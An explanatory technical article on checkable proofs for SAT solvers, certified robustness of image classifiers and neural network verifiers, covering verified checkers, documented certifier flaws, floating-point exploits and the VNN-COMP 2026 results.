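Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could determine whether the positive whole numbers can be divided into two parts so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c². *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that they cannot. Such a division exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. The proof used one variable per number to record which part it belongs to, and two clauses per triple to prevent all three numbers from sharing a part.

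A computer can check a division of the first 7,824 numbers in a second. To prove that no such division exists for the first 7,825, Heule and colleagues split the problem into a million cases and had solvers refute each one. This took about 35,000 processor hours, or two days on 800 processor cores. The DRAT proofs took up almost 200 terabytes, or 14 terabytes after compression.

Heule and colleagues checked the proofs and published a 68-gigabyte file that records how they split the cases. To repeat the check, someone must first regenerate the proofs from this file, which takes about 13,000 processor hours, and then check them, which takes another 16,000. The two steps together take nearly as much computation as the original search, although the checker is a far simpler program than the solver.

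The computation partly explains why 7,825 fails. In every valid division of the smaller numbers, 5,180 and 5,865 are in one part, while 625 and 7,800 are in the other. Since 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825², adding 7,825 to either part would complete a Pythagorean triple. The arithmetic is easy to confirm, but the claim about every valid division again depends on the computer search.

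In 2016 the result depended on an unverified checker and on a 19-line C program that generated the clauses. Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp later repeated the check with a verified checker. They also used the proof assistant Coq to prove that the clauses express the original problem.

### Verified checkers

LRAT's simplicity made it practical to verify a checker. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) mentions an early verified checker written in ACL2, another proof assistant. Tan, Heule and Myreen went further in 2021 with cake_lpr, whose soundness proof covers the machine code that runs, because a verified compiler for the language CakeML produced that code. Users of cake_lpr need not trust an ordinary compiler, but they still rely on the proof assistant, the operating system and the hardware.

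Philipp's tests suggest the effort is worthwhile. DRAT-trim interprets a number with a leading zero as octal, so it reads −010 as −8. Given the clauses "x8" and "not x10", with the second written as −010, it wrongly found a contradiction and accepted a one-line proof. A companion program, lrat-check, accepted an empty clause with no hints.

Philipp had AI agents write and verify a new LRAT checker in Rust. On 29 proofs it ran about eight times as fast as cake_lpr, though its users have to trust the Rust compiler. In tests that inserted faults into the checker, one altered version printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. That version still passed verification because the soundness proof did not yet cover the step that reports the result.

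A verified checker can also receive a valid proof about the wrong formula. Sundance, a solver for program verification, ignored commands that withdraw earlier assumptions, so it could report that a satisfiable problem was unsatisfiable and supply a correct proof for a different problem. Philipp's LRAT checker accepted that proof. The checker has to read the original problem itself to prevent this error.

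### Formulas with no short proof

Every unsatisfiable propositional formula has a proof, since one can rule out all 2^n assignments to its n variables in turn, whereas elsewhere in mathematics some truths have no proof in a given system. The difficulty is that proofs can be very long.

*Resolution* is a proof system with one rule: from "x or A" and "not x or B", derive "A or B". Line 5 of the proof above is a single resolution step that combines clauses 1 and 2 to eliminate b. A short series of resolution steps can replace any RUP step, so if a formula has only very long resolution proofs, its RUP proofs must be very long too.

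In 1985 Armin Haken studied formulas stating that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two sharing a hole. These formulas are unsatisfiable because there are more pigeons than holes. With ten holes, the formula has only 110 variables and 561 clauses, but Haken proved that the shortest resolution proof of unsatisfiability grows exponentially with n.

*Extended resolution*, a stronger system that also allows definitions of new variables, can avoid the problem. Stephen Cook had used it in 1976 to give short proofs of the same fact. Suppose n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes. Removing the last pigeon and the last hole, and moving any pigeon that loses its hole into the one the removed pigeon left, gives an arrangement of n pigeons in n − 1 holes. The proof defines variables for this new arrangement and repeats the step until two pigeons share one hole. Heule and colleagues point out that DRAT is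 as powerful as extended resolution, up to a polynomial difference in proof length, so these formulas also have short DRAT proofs. A solver still has to find the definitions, and most solvers rarely introduce any.

In 1979, Cook and Robert Reckhow formalized the question of whether some proof system has short proofs for every unsatisfiable formula. They allowed any sound and complete checker that runs in time polynomial in the length of the formula and proof. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate, and in coNP if every "no" answer does. Primality is in both. Satisfiability is in NP, and Cook and Reckhow showed that some system has polynomial-length proofs for all unsatisfiable formulas exactly when NP = coNP.

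Most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP differ. If so, every proof system, including any not yet invented, has unsatisfiable formulas whose shortest proofs grow faster than any polynomial. Proving that NP and coNP differ would also prove that P and NP differ. Researchers are far from a general answer. Go Check Yourself's *Complexity theory and proof complexity* (2026) lists the length of proofs as an open problem even for a system weaker than extended resolution.

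### The 2026 algorithm for 3-SAT

In 3-SAT, each clause has at most three literals. The Exponential Time Hypothesis of 1999 held that any algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c greater than zero. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new algorithms take 2^O(n log log n / √log n) steps for clauses of any fixed length. As n grows, the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of n.

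Both algorithms are deterministic (Dias and Lima, *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, 2026; Anthropic, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, 2026), and both count the satisfying assignments. A complete record of a run that counts zero solutions is therefore a proof that none exist, provided the algorithm is correct, and Lean has checked proofs of correctness for both. If a randomised algorithm can miss solutions, a run that finds none is only evidence that none exist.

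It follows that every unsatisfiable formula with clauses of a fixed length has a proof of subexponential length in a system whose checker retraces the algorithm's steps. This also refutes a 2016 conjecture by Marco Carmosino and colleagues that, for long enough clauses, checking even the best possible proof of unsatisfiability takes nearly 2^n steps.

Subexponential lengths can still be far greater than polynomial ones, so the algorithms do not settle whether NP equals coNP. Brunner and colleagues note that the algorithms also do not refute an older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. It implies that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1. The algorithms do not contradict Haken's theorem either, because it concerns only resolution. Chvátal and Szemerédi proved in 1988 that typical random 3-SAT formulas with enough clauses to be unsatisfiable need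 resolution proofs of length exponential in n. So nobody can rewrite the new algorithms' runs as resolution proofs of similar length.

The gain does not extend to all of NP either. Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that translating the travelling salesman problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables for the new algorithm to help. Translating it to 3-SAT therefore does not shorten a proof that every tour has at least a given length.

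Practical SAT proofs will not get shorter either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's faster version searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

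## Certified robustness of image classifiers, and certifiers that were wrong

A classifier is robust on a picture if no small change to the picture changes the label it gives. "Robust" is therefore a negative answer, like a solver's "unsatisfiable". Researchers want proofs of robustness because attackers can usually find an *adversarial example*, a picture altered too slightly for people to notice that gets a different label. Designers proposed many defences and tested them against the attacks known at the time, but Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that stronger attacks later defeated most of them.

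A classifier is *locally robust* at an input x, with radius ε, if it gives the same label to x and to every input within distance ε of x. Distance here usually means Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), an attacker limited to a radius of 1 can turn one black pixel white, or change 1,000 pixels by 8/255 each.

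A *certifier* is a program that declares a particular output of a network robust, which means stable but not necessarily correct. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that if a network is confidently wrong about a picture, a certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout the ball. Researchers therefore report *verified robust accuracy*, the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly and the certifier declares robust.

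### A certificate from the margin

A classifier computes a score for each label and picks the label with the highest score. The *margin* over another label is the winning label's score minus the other label's score. A number L is a *Lipschitz bound* on the margin if the margin never changes by more than L times the distance the input moves. Moving the input by at most ε then changes the margin by at most L × ε, so if the margin at x is greater than L × ε, it stays positive throughout the ball of radius ε around x. If this holds for every other label, each with its own L, the classifier is robust at x.

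For example, suppose a classifier gives a picture with two pixels, of brightness p and q, a "cat" score of 4p + q and a "dog" score of p + 5q. The margin for "cat" is then 3p − 4q, and the smallest valid L is the length of the vector (3, −4), which is 5. If p = 0.9 and q = 0.05, the margin is 2.5. For ε = 0.4, L × ε is 2, which is below the margin, so the certifier accepts "cat" as robust. For ε = 0.6, L × ε is 3, so the certifier rejects it. This rejection is correct because the picture with p = 0.54 and q = 0.53 is exactly 0.6 away from the original and scores 2.69 for "cat" but 3.19 for "dog".

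Suppose a faulty certifier uses L = 4. For ε = 0.6 it calculates 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, which is less than 2.5, so it certifies the fragile output as robust. An L that is too small makes the certifier unsound, whereas one that is too large only makes it fail to certify some robust outputs.

A deep network applies many layers in turn. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, and all but the last then usually apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The *operator norm* of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so it cannot increase the distance between two vectors. The bound for the whole network is the product of the operator norms of all layers except the last, multiplied by the length of the difference between two rows of the last matrix. In the example that length was 5, so two earlier layers with operator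 norms 2 and 1.5 would raise L to 15.

This product is calculated as if every layer stretched the same change as much as it can, so for an ordinary network it is usually far too large to be useful. In 2021 Klas Leino and colleagues introduced a training method that rewards networks for having margins large enough to pass the check. A large margin is not enough without a small L. In an example by Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network's margin on one picture fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while a network built to have a small Lipschitz bound was certifiably robust on the same picture up to a distance of 0.24.

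Given the bounds, checking an output takes only a few operations per label. Verifiers that divide the ball into smaller regions can be more precise but take longer.

A radius alone can't be checked, though people in the field often call it a certificate. To repeat the check, a third party needs the image, the radius and the network's weights. They can then recompute the scores and the bounds without trusting the original certifier. If the owner keeps the weights secret, outsiders have to take L on trust.

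### Randomised smoothing

Lipschitz bounds are hard to obtain for large networks that weren't trained with them in mind. *Randomised smoothing* avoids analysing the network. It adds random noise to each pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and uses the original network, called the base classifier, to label the noisy picture. The *smoothed classifier* gives each picture the label that the base classifier is most likely to output under such noise.

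Suppose the base classifier answers "cat" on at least a fraction p of noisy copies of x, where p is more than one half. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier answers "cat" everywhere within the radius

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Cohen and colleagues proved the guarantee by finding, among all base classifiers that answer "cat" with probability p at x, the one whose probability of answering "cat" falls the most when the attacker moves the picture by a distance d. That classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Its probability of answering "cat" falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than R. They also proved that p alone cannot justify a larger radius.

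Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates it. It first labels 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label. It then labels 100,000 new copies, counts how many get that label, and calculates a lower bound on p that is wrong with probability at most 0.001.

In the most favourable case, all 100,000 copies get the same label. If the true probability of that label were p, this would happen with probability p^100,000. Setting this equal to 0.001 gives the lower bound, 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.999931. Φ⁻¹ of this bound is about 3.81, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 1.9, the largest possible with this many samples. A radius of 2.5 would take about 24 million samples, all with the same label. If only 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agreed, the radius would drop to about 1.15.

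The certificate is statistical, so someone who certifies 10,000 pictures at this error rate should allow for about ten false certificates. But the method works with any base classifier. Cohen and colleagues applied it to ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 possible labels, where no other certified defence had worked at full resolution. They reached a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3. Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds.

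To repeat the check, a third party needs the base classifier, the picture, σ, the number of samples and the permitted error rate. They should also generate their own noise rather than rely on a record of the producer's 100,000 answers, because the producer could have invented those answers or repeated the experiment until it went well. The calculation also assumes that each answer is independent of earlier ones. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that returns one label for its first million calls and another afterwards. A careful tester would therefore prevent the classifier from keeping memory between calls.

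The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. Anyone who deploys the base classifier without the noise gets no guarantee.

### Three flaws in a published certifier

Leino's group published a certifier with its training method. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three ways to make the certifier accept outputs that are not robust.

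The most damaging flaw came from a precaution against dividing by zero. To estimate an operator norm, the certifier works in rounds. In each round, it multiplies a vector by the layer's matrix and its transpose, then divides the result by its length to rescale it to length 1. The code added 10⁻⁹ to the length before dividing. If a layer has small weights, the vector may be shorter than 10⁻⁹, so the division leaves it much too short. For a layer with a single weight of 0.00001, the certifier estimated an operator norm of about 0.0000094.

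Tobler and colleagues exploited this with a network for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They trained the network without trying to make it robust, and it labelled 98.45% of the digits correctly. They then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last layer. The two changes cancel out, so the network behaves as before and its true Lipschitz constants hardly change. But the certifier's estimates of those constants fell sharply, and it reported a verified robust accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test digits, and the certifier had declared all 8,682 robust. The true robust accuracy was therefore at most about 13%. An attacker could publish such a network online, and users who checked it with the certifier would believe it was robust.

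Another flaw was in how the certifier handled ties. When it compared the winning label with its competitors, it excluded every label whose score equalled the winning score, instead of only the winner. If all the scores were equal, no competitors were left, and it certified the output as robust at any radius. A tie is the least robust output possible, because the slightest change can break it. Tobler and colleagues searched for inputs that made every score zero, and found them for networks trained on three image datasets.

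The remaining flaw came from rounding. In a toy network with weights of about 10⁻³⁸, close to the smallest that the number format can represent at full precision, the certifier rounded the Lipschitz bounds to zero. It then accepted every output at every radius.

### Why power iteration errs on the unsafe side

*Power iteration*, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and rescales it, would be unsound even without the bug. Each round turns the vector towards the direction that the matrix stretches most, and the estimate is how much the matrix stretches the current vector. The matrix stretches no vector by more than its operator norm, so the estimate approaches the norm from below. If the starting vector is at right angles to the most-stretched direction, the estimate may never converge to the norm.

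Tobler and colleagues instead used *Gram iteration*, which approaches the operator norm from above. It starts from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries, which is never smaller than the operator norm. Each round multiplies the matrix's transpose by the matrix, which squares the operator norm. Taking the Frobenius norm of the result and undoing the squaring gives a tighter upper bound.

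The difference is visible for a matrix that stretches one direction by 3 and the perpendicular direction by 2, so its operator norm is 3. In this example, power iteration starts from a vector halfway between the two directions.

| Rounds | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.55 | 3.61 |
| 1 | 2.86 | 3.14 |
| 2 | 2.97 | 3.01 |

After two rounds, both estimates are within about 1% of the true value, but only the Gram iteration estimate is safe to use in a certifier.

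### What the verified certifier proves

Tobler and colleagues wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in checker for proofs about programs. They proved that whenever the certifier accepts an output at radius ε, every input within ε of the original gets the same label. The proof covers the code that computes the Lipschitz bounds and the code that compares them with the margins. The certifier calculates with exact fractions, so its own arithmetic cannot introduce rounding errors. They did not try to prove anything about the training procedure. Like Mehlhorn's group with its graph algorithms, they verified the program that checks the result.

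On a network trained to be robust, the verified certifier accepted 95.74% of the MNIST digits at radius 0.3, and Leino's accepted 95.76%. These results are so close on an honestly trained network that ordinary testing would probably not have exposed the flaws. Attacks showed that at most 97.46% of the digits were robust, so the verified certifier rejected few robust ones. Computing the bounds took 17 minutes for this network and 19 hours for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. After that, each output took about 8 milliseconds to check.

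The proof assumes the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and two standard facts about operator norms without proving them in Dafny. Users must also trust Dafny and its compiler. The certifier handles only networks with fully connected layers, ReLU and no *biases*, the constants that most networks add after each matrix multiplication. Its most serious limitation is that the specification describes a network that calculates with real numbers, which no deployed network does.

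### Real numbers and floating point

Computers usually store numbers in *floating point*, with a fixed number of significant binary digits. In the 32-bit format, adding 1 to 2^24 and then subtracting 2^24 gives 0, because the format has no room for the last digit of 2^24 + 1. The 64-bit format gives 1. The order of operations matters too, since subtracting 2^24 before adding 1 gives 1 in both formats. Hardware that does many additions in parallel may change the order from one run to the next.

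Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed how an attacker can exploit this. They built networks with hidden behaviour that depends on the precision or order of the calculations. For instance, a network could compute 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 and use the result as a switch. Such a network can be robust in real arithmetic and still give entirely different labels on the machine where it runs. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. More precise arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the verifier would still analyse a different function from the one that runs.

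Randomised smoothing has a similar weakness. Voráček and Hein constructed a classifier for a single pixel that subtracts 210/255 from its input, adds 210/255 back, and answers 1 if it recovers the input exactly. When the input was 210/255 plus noise, the classifier answered 1 for all 100,000 samples. When the input was 0 plus noise, it answered 1 only 46% of the time, because rounding changed the number in the other samples. With σ = 0.5, the standard calculation gives a radius of 1.9 around 210/255, as in the favourable case above. Yet the smoothed classifier gives a different label at 0, which is only 0.82 away.

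Voráček and Hein extended the trick to photographs and built a classifier with 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, although every one had an adversarial example within distance 1. They compare the danger to the diesel scandal, in which carmakers' software detected the emissions test. They also gave a sound version of smoothing that needs almost no extra computation for ordinary digital images. On the normal classifiers they tested, its certificates were very similar to those from the unsound version, so the problem seems to matter mainly when someone sets out to cheat.

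Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined whether rounding errors in the network could also invalidate certificates from the verified certifier he had helped to write. A Lipschitz certifier overestimates how fast margins change, which could leave enough room to absorb these errors. For ordinary networks, the room was nearly enough, and Murray found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less. A search among ordinary digital images found none at the standard radii.

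Murray then altered the MNIST network by adding 1,000,000 to every value in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect again in the output layer. In real arithmetic this changes almost nothing. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers near one million are about 0.06 apart, so rounding destroys much of the information in the scores. The altered network still labelled 98.33% of the digits correctly, and the real-number check accepted 9,549 of them as robust. For 24 of those, he found another image within the radius that the network labelled differently. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and 370 on CIFAR-10. The Dafny proof does not cover networks with biases, as these have, but biases do not affect the Lipschitz calculation, so the certificates would have been valid in real arithmetic.

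A larger L cannot solve the problem. Rounding can move a network's output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the network that actually runs has no Lipschitz bound at all. Murray's solution keeps the real-number bound and adds an allowance for rounding. The margin that the network computes at x must now exceed

L × ε + E₁ + E₂

where E₁ limits the rounding error in the margin at x and E₂ limits it at every other input in the ball. The check also has to establish that no number in the calculation becomes too large for the format. The table shows the share of test pictures that each version accepts as robust. The last column uses measurements from a 64-bit run of the network to calculate smaller allowances.

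| Test set | Radius | Real-number check | Floating-point check | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The new certifier rejected all the false certificates that Murray had found. It also computes the bounds for the CIFAR-10 network in about 20 seconds instead of many hours. But it accepts nothing when networks run in a 16-bit format, which is common for large models.

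Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, with AI writing much of the formal proof. The certifier itself is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python that users must trust, whereas the older certifier's code is verified. The new specification is more realistic than the older one, which ignores rounding. However, it assumes standard rounding rules, which specialised AI hardware does not always follow.

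Another approach translates the network into a C program and applies software verifiers that model floating-point arithmetic directly. It works only for small networks so far. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the verifier ESBMC in its basic configuration solved 162 of 912 tasks correctly and ran out of time or memory on the rest. Another tool, PeSCo, wrongly reported in ten cases that the property held.

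A third party also needs to know what arithmetic the deployed network uses. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes software that reproduces the matrix multiplications of Nvidia's graphics processors bit for bit on an ordinary processor, if the user knows which model of graphics processor ran them. An auditor could use this software to recompute the exact scores for one picture, but that proves nothing about the other pictures in the ball.

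### Are small balls the right specification?

Even a sound certificate covers only the ball, and many realistic changes to a picture fall outside it. The MNIST radius of 0.3 lets an attacker change one pixel by 76 brightness levels, or all 784 pixels by fewer than three levels each. If the digit 1 is drawn as a white vertical line 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide, shifting it sideways by one pixel turns 20 white pixels black and 20 black pixels white. This moves the picture a distance of √40, or about 6.3, which is more than 20 times the radius. Stickers, fog and a change of camera angle can also move a picture far outside the ball without changing what it shows.

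Enlarging the ball would not help, because Euclidean distance does not match people's sense of which pictures mean the same thing. Adding a horizontal bar of eight white pixels turns the 1 into a 7, at a distance of only √8, or about 2.8. Any ball that contains the shifted 1 therefore also contains a 7, and a classifier that is robust throughout that ball gives both the same label, so it must get one of them wrong.

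The usual reply is that robustness within a small ball is a minimum standard. A classifier that gives different labels to two pictures that look identical is faulty, whatever other threats it faces. A sound certificate rules out that fault for one picture against every attack within the radius, including those nobody has invented yet. This is a good reason to want such certificates, but it does not show that a classifier with many of them is any more robust to stickers or fog.

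The Lipschitz argument also works for other distances, as long as someone can prove a bound. Voráček and Hein mention distances based on how much brightness has to move between pixels and on human perception. For text, Brau and colleagues describe certificates that count how many edits an attacker may make. Someone still has to decide which distance fits the threat. The attention layers in transformers, the networks behind most language models, have no Lipschitz bound unless designers modify them. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those for convolutional networks, an older design common in image recognition.

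## Neural network verifiers: from a verdict to a checkable proof

A Lipschitz certifier reduces a network to a few bounds, which is fast, but the bounds are often too loose to prove robustness. Neural network verifiers instead follow the calculation through individual neurons. This takes far more computation, but it can prove robustness in cases where a Lipschitz bound can't. Verifiers can also handle other specifications, such as rules for an aircraft's collision-avoidance system.

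### Bounds and case splits

Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, give a small network as an example. Its two inputs, p and q, lie between 0 and 1, and it computes

- a = ReLU(2p + q)
- b = ReLU(q − p)
- y = 2b − a

Suppose the specification requires y to stay below 1.5. The verifier starts with *bound propagation*, which carries ranges forward from layer to layer. Since 2p + q lies between 0 and 3, so does a. Since q − p lies between −1 and 1, b lies between 0 and 1. These ranges allow y to be as large as 2 × 1 − 0 = 2, so they don't prove the specification. The estimate is loose because b reaches 1 only when p = 0 and q = 1, and then a is 1 rather than 0.

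The verifier now splits the problem at b, the only ReLU whose input can be either positive or negative. If q − p is at least 0, then b = q − p, and y simplifies to q − 4p, which is at most 1. If q − p is at most 0, then b = 0 and y = −(2p + q), which is at most 0. In both cases y stays below 1.5, so the specification holds.

With n undecided ReLUs, there may be 2^n cases. Deciding whether a ReLU network can violate even a simple specification is NP-complete. Verifiers therefore use bounds to settle as many ReLUs as they can before splitting the rest into cases. The strongest tools carry linear formulas forward instead of plain ranges, and process many cases in parallel on GPUs.

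A neural network verifier returns "violated" with an input that anyone can test, but it usually returns "holds" without a proof, like a SAT solver that returns only "unsatisfiable".

### What the 2026 contest could catch

In VNN-COMP 2026, one wrong answer cancelled fifteen correct ones. If one tool answered "holds" and another "violated", the "violated" answer had to be backed by a counterexample. Under that year's stricter rules, Ladner and colleagues checked the counterexample by running the network on it in a fixed software environment. They acknowledge that an input very close to the limit might still pass in one environment and fail in another.

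The table gives results for six of the thirteen tools in the main track, which had 3,373 instances.

| Tool | Place | Credited "violated" answers | Credited "holds" answers | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 1,161 | 1,947 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 998 | 1,639 | 94 |
| nnenum | 11 | 695 | 683 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 12 | 355 | 204 | 2 |
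| Agate | 13 | 0 | 254 | 955 |

The last column counts both bad counterexamples and false claims of safety. Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug corrupted the tool's counterexamples, which fits its score of zero in the "violated" column. Most of Agate's 955 errors are therefore probably bad counterexamples.

SobolBox's result shows that the contest's scoring cannot distinguish a proof from a good guess unless another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox samples inputs, searches nearby for the most extreme outputs, and answers "holds" if the range it has found contains no violation. This proves nothing about the inputs it did not try, and its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". The contest still gave credit for 204 of them and recorded only two errors for the tool.

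Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It came second with no recorded errors, which is a strong result for AI-written code. A user who distrusts such code has no proof to check for any of its 1,947 "holds" verdicts, but the winner's 1,982 also came without checkable proofs.

### Planted counterexamples

In the 2023 contest, the verifier Marabou reported "holds" for every instance in a set of small vision transformers. No participant had found a counterexample to any of them, but the organisers later found that Marabou's results were unsound. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a more direct test that uses networks with known counterexamples.

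To build one, they chose a random input near the edge of the permitted region and trained the network to mislabel it by a narrow margin while resisting attacks everywhere else. They kept only the counterexamples that strong attacks had failed to find, which left 206 in 26 models. They also included ordinary instances so that developers could not assume "holds" was always wrong.

The benchmark caught three of the four verifiers they tested:

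- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT gave false "holds" verdicts on two of the four networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces small windows of an image with their averages.
- The 2023 version of Marabou gave false verdicts on 29 of 30 planted instances in three other networks. Its developers suspected a problem in how it used an external solver.
- PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave none, although neither could handle the two transformers in the benchmark.

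α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Both relied on a software library called auto_LiRPA, which assumed that each pooling window starts where the previous one ends. Anyone who compared the two tools would have seen them agree and might have taken this as confirmation. The library's developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases.

The 2026 contest included a new version of SoundnessBench and 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas whose answers the organisers knew in advance. Tests like these can expose an unsound verifier, but a verifier that passes them could still wrongly report that a property holds.

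### A contradiction for every case

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) modified Marabou to output a proof with each "holds" verdict, as described in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. The proof is a tree whose root is the assumption that some input violates the specification. Each branching point splits the problem at one ReLU, and each leaf contains a short proof that the constraints collected along the path to it contradict each other.

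Take a network with a single neuron, y = ReLU(x), where x lies between −1 and 1. To prove that y stays below 1.5, the verifier assumes that y is at least 1.5 and refutes that assumption in two cases.

| Case | Constraints | Their sum |
|---|---|---|
| x ≥ 0, so y = x | 1.5 ≤ y, y = x, x ≤ 1 | 1.5 + y + x ≤ y + x + 1, which simplifies to 0 ≤ −0.5 |
| x ≤ 0, so y = 0 | 1.5 ≤ y, y = 0 | 1.5 + y ≤ y, which simplifies to 0 ≤ −1.5 |

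Both results are false, so no input gives y ≥ 1.5.

Usually the constraints have to be multiplied by suitable numbers before the variables cancel. In the earlier network, the first case gave y = q − 4p. Adding y ≥ 1.5, q ≤ 1 and four times 0 ≤ p again gives 0 ≤ −0.5, so y ≥ 1.5 is impossible in that case. The list of multipliers is called a *Farkas vector*, after Gyula Farkas, whose lemma guarantees that one exists whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

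Checking the multipliers takes only multiplication and addition, although finding them requires an algorithm for linear constraints. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that checking time grows linearly with the number of non-zero coefficients and the length of the fractions. According to *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025), a contradiction in d dimensions needs at most d + 1 constraints.

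The checker must also confirm that the root matches the original question and that every split covers both sides of a ReLU. Otherwise a proof could leave out a difficult case. Marabou also tightens bounds in ways that no linear combination can justify. For example, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, its input must be at most 5. The proof records such steps as lemmas, and the checker checks each against a fixed list of permitted rules.

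Isac and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Marabou returned "holds" for 113 of 180 questions, and producing proofs added 5.7% to its running time on average. The proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves in total, of which 77 failed the check, probably because of rounding errors in Marabou. The other 97 proofs passed in full, leaving 16 with at least one failed leaf. The solver cvc5 then showed that the constraints at all 77 leaves were contradictory, taking less than 20 seconds for each, so Marabou's verdicts were right even for the 16 questions whose proofs had failed.

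In the experiment, Isac and colleagues switched off parts of Marabou that could not yet produce proofs, and the proofs did not cover Marabou's preprocessing of each question.

### A verified checker for the proofs

The original checker was a C++ program that used floating-point arithmetic, so its own rounding errors could affect whether it accepted a proof. Desmartin and colleagues wrote a replacement that uses exact arithmetic. They wrote it in Imandra, a system that uses the same language for programs and for proofs about them.

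They proved in Imandra that if the multipliers at a leaf produce a contradiction, the constraints there have no solution. For the whole checker to be sound, it must also accept only valid lemmas and only splits that cover every case. They proved some of the facts needed for this but left the complete proof for later, so the word "certified" in their title applies only to the core of the checker. Their tests also showed a tradeoff for greater reliability, since the new checker handled large proofs less well than the C++ one.

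### Making the proofs smaller

In the worst case, the number of leaves grows exponentially with the number of neurons. A method that always produced short proofs would show that NP = coNP, as it would for proofs of unsatisfiability in SAT. Even for small networks, the proofs can exhaust a computer's memory. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) repeated the ACAS Xu test with 16 GB of memory, and the original method ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 questions.

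Marabou stores many irrelevant lemmas. The new method works backwards from each contradiction and keeps only the lemmas used to derive it. It can also discard some of these if there is still a contradiction without them. For example, if a leaf ends in 0 ≤ −2 and removing a lemma changes this to 0 ≤ −1, the lemma can be discarded because 0 ≤ −1 is also false.

Across six sets of networks, the best version made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. For ACAS Xu, the average proof shrank from about 302,000 Farkas vectors to 53,000, and checking it took 8 seconds instead of 66. Removing unused lemmas was enough to eliminate out-of-memory failures, and the number of "holds" verdicts with proofs rose from 82 to 107.

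For a larger network that classifies handwritten digits, checking a proof before pruning took 1,633 seconds on average, while finding one took 1,278. Pruning cut the checking time to as little as 266 seconds. These checking times are for the C++ checker and do not measure how long a verified checker would take.

Ladner and colleagues list compulsory proofs for "holds" verdicts as a longer-term goal of VNN-COMP. The SAT Competition made proofs compulsory in 2013, but the fastest neural network verifiers are not the ones with the best-developed proofs. The leading entries in 2026 relied on graphics processors and bound propagation, whereas Marabou, which did not take part, builds its proofs from a slower search. To produce proofs, a verifier must also switch off any shortcut without a known proof rule.

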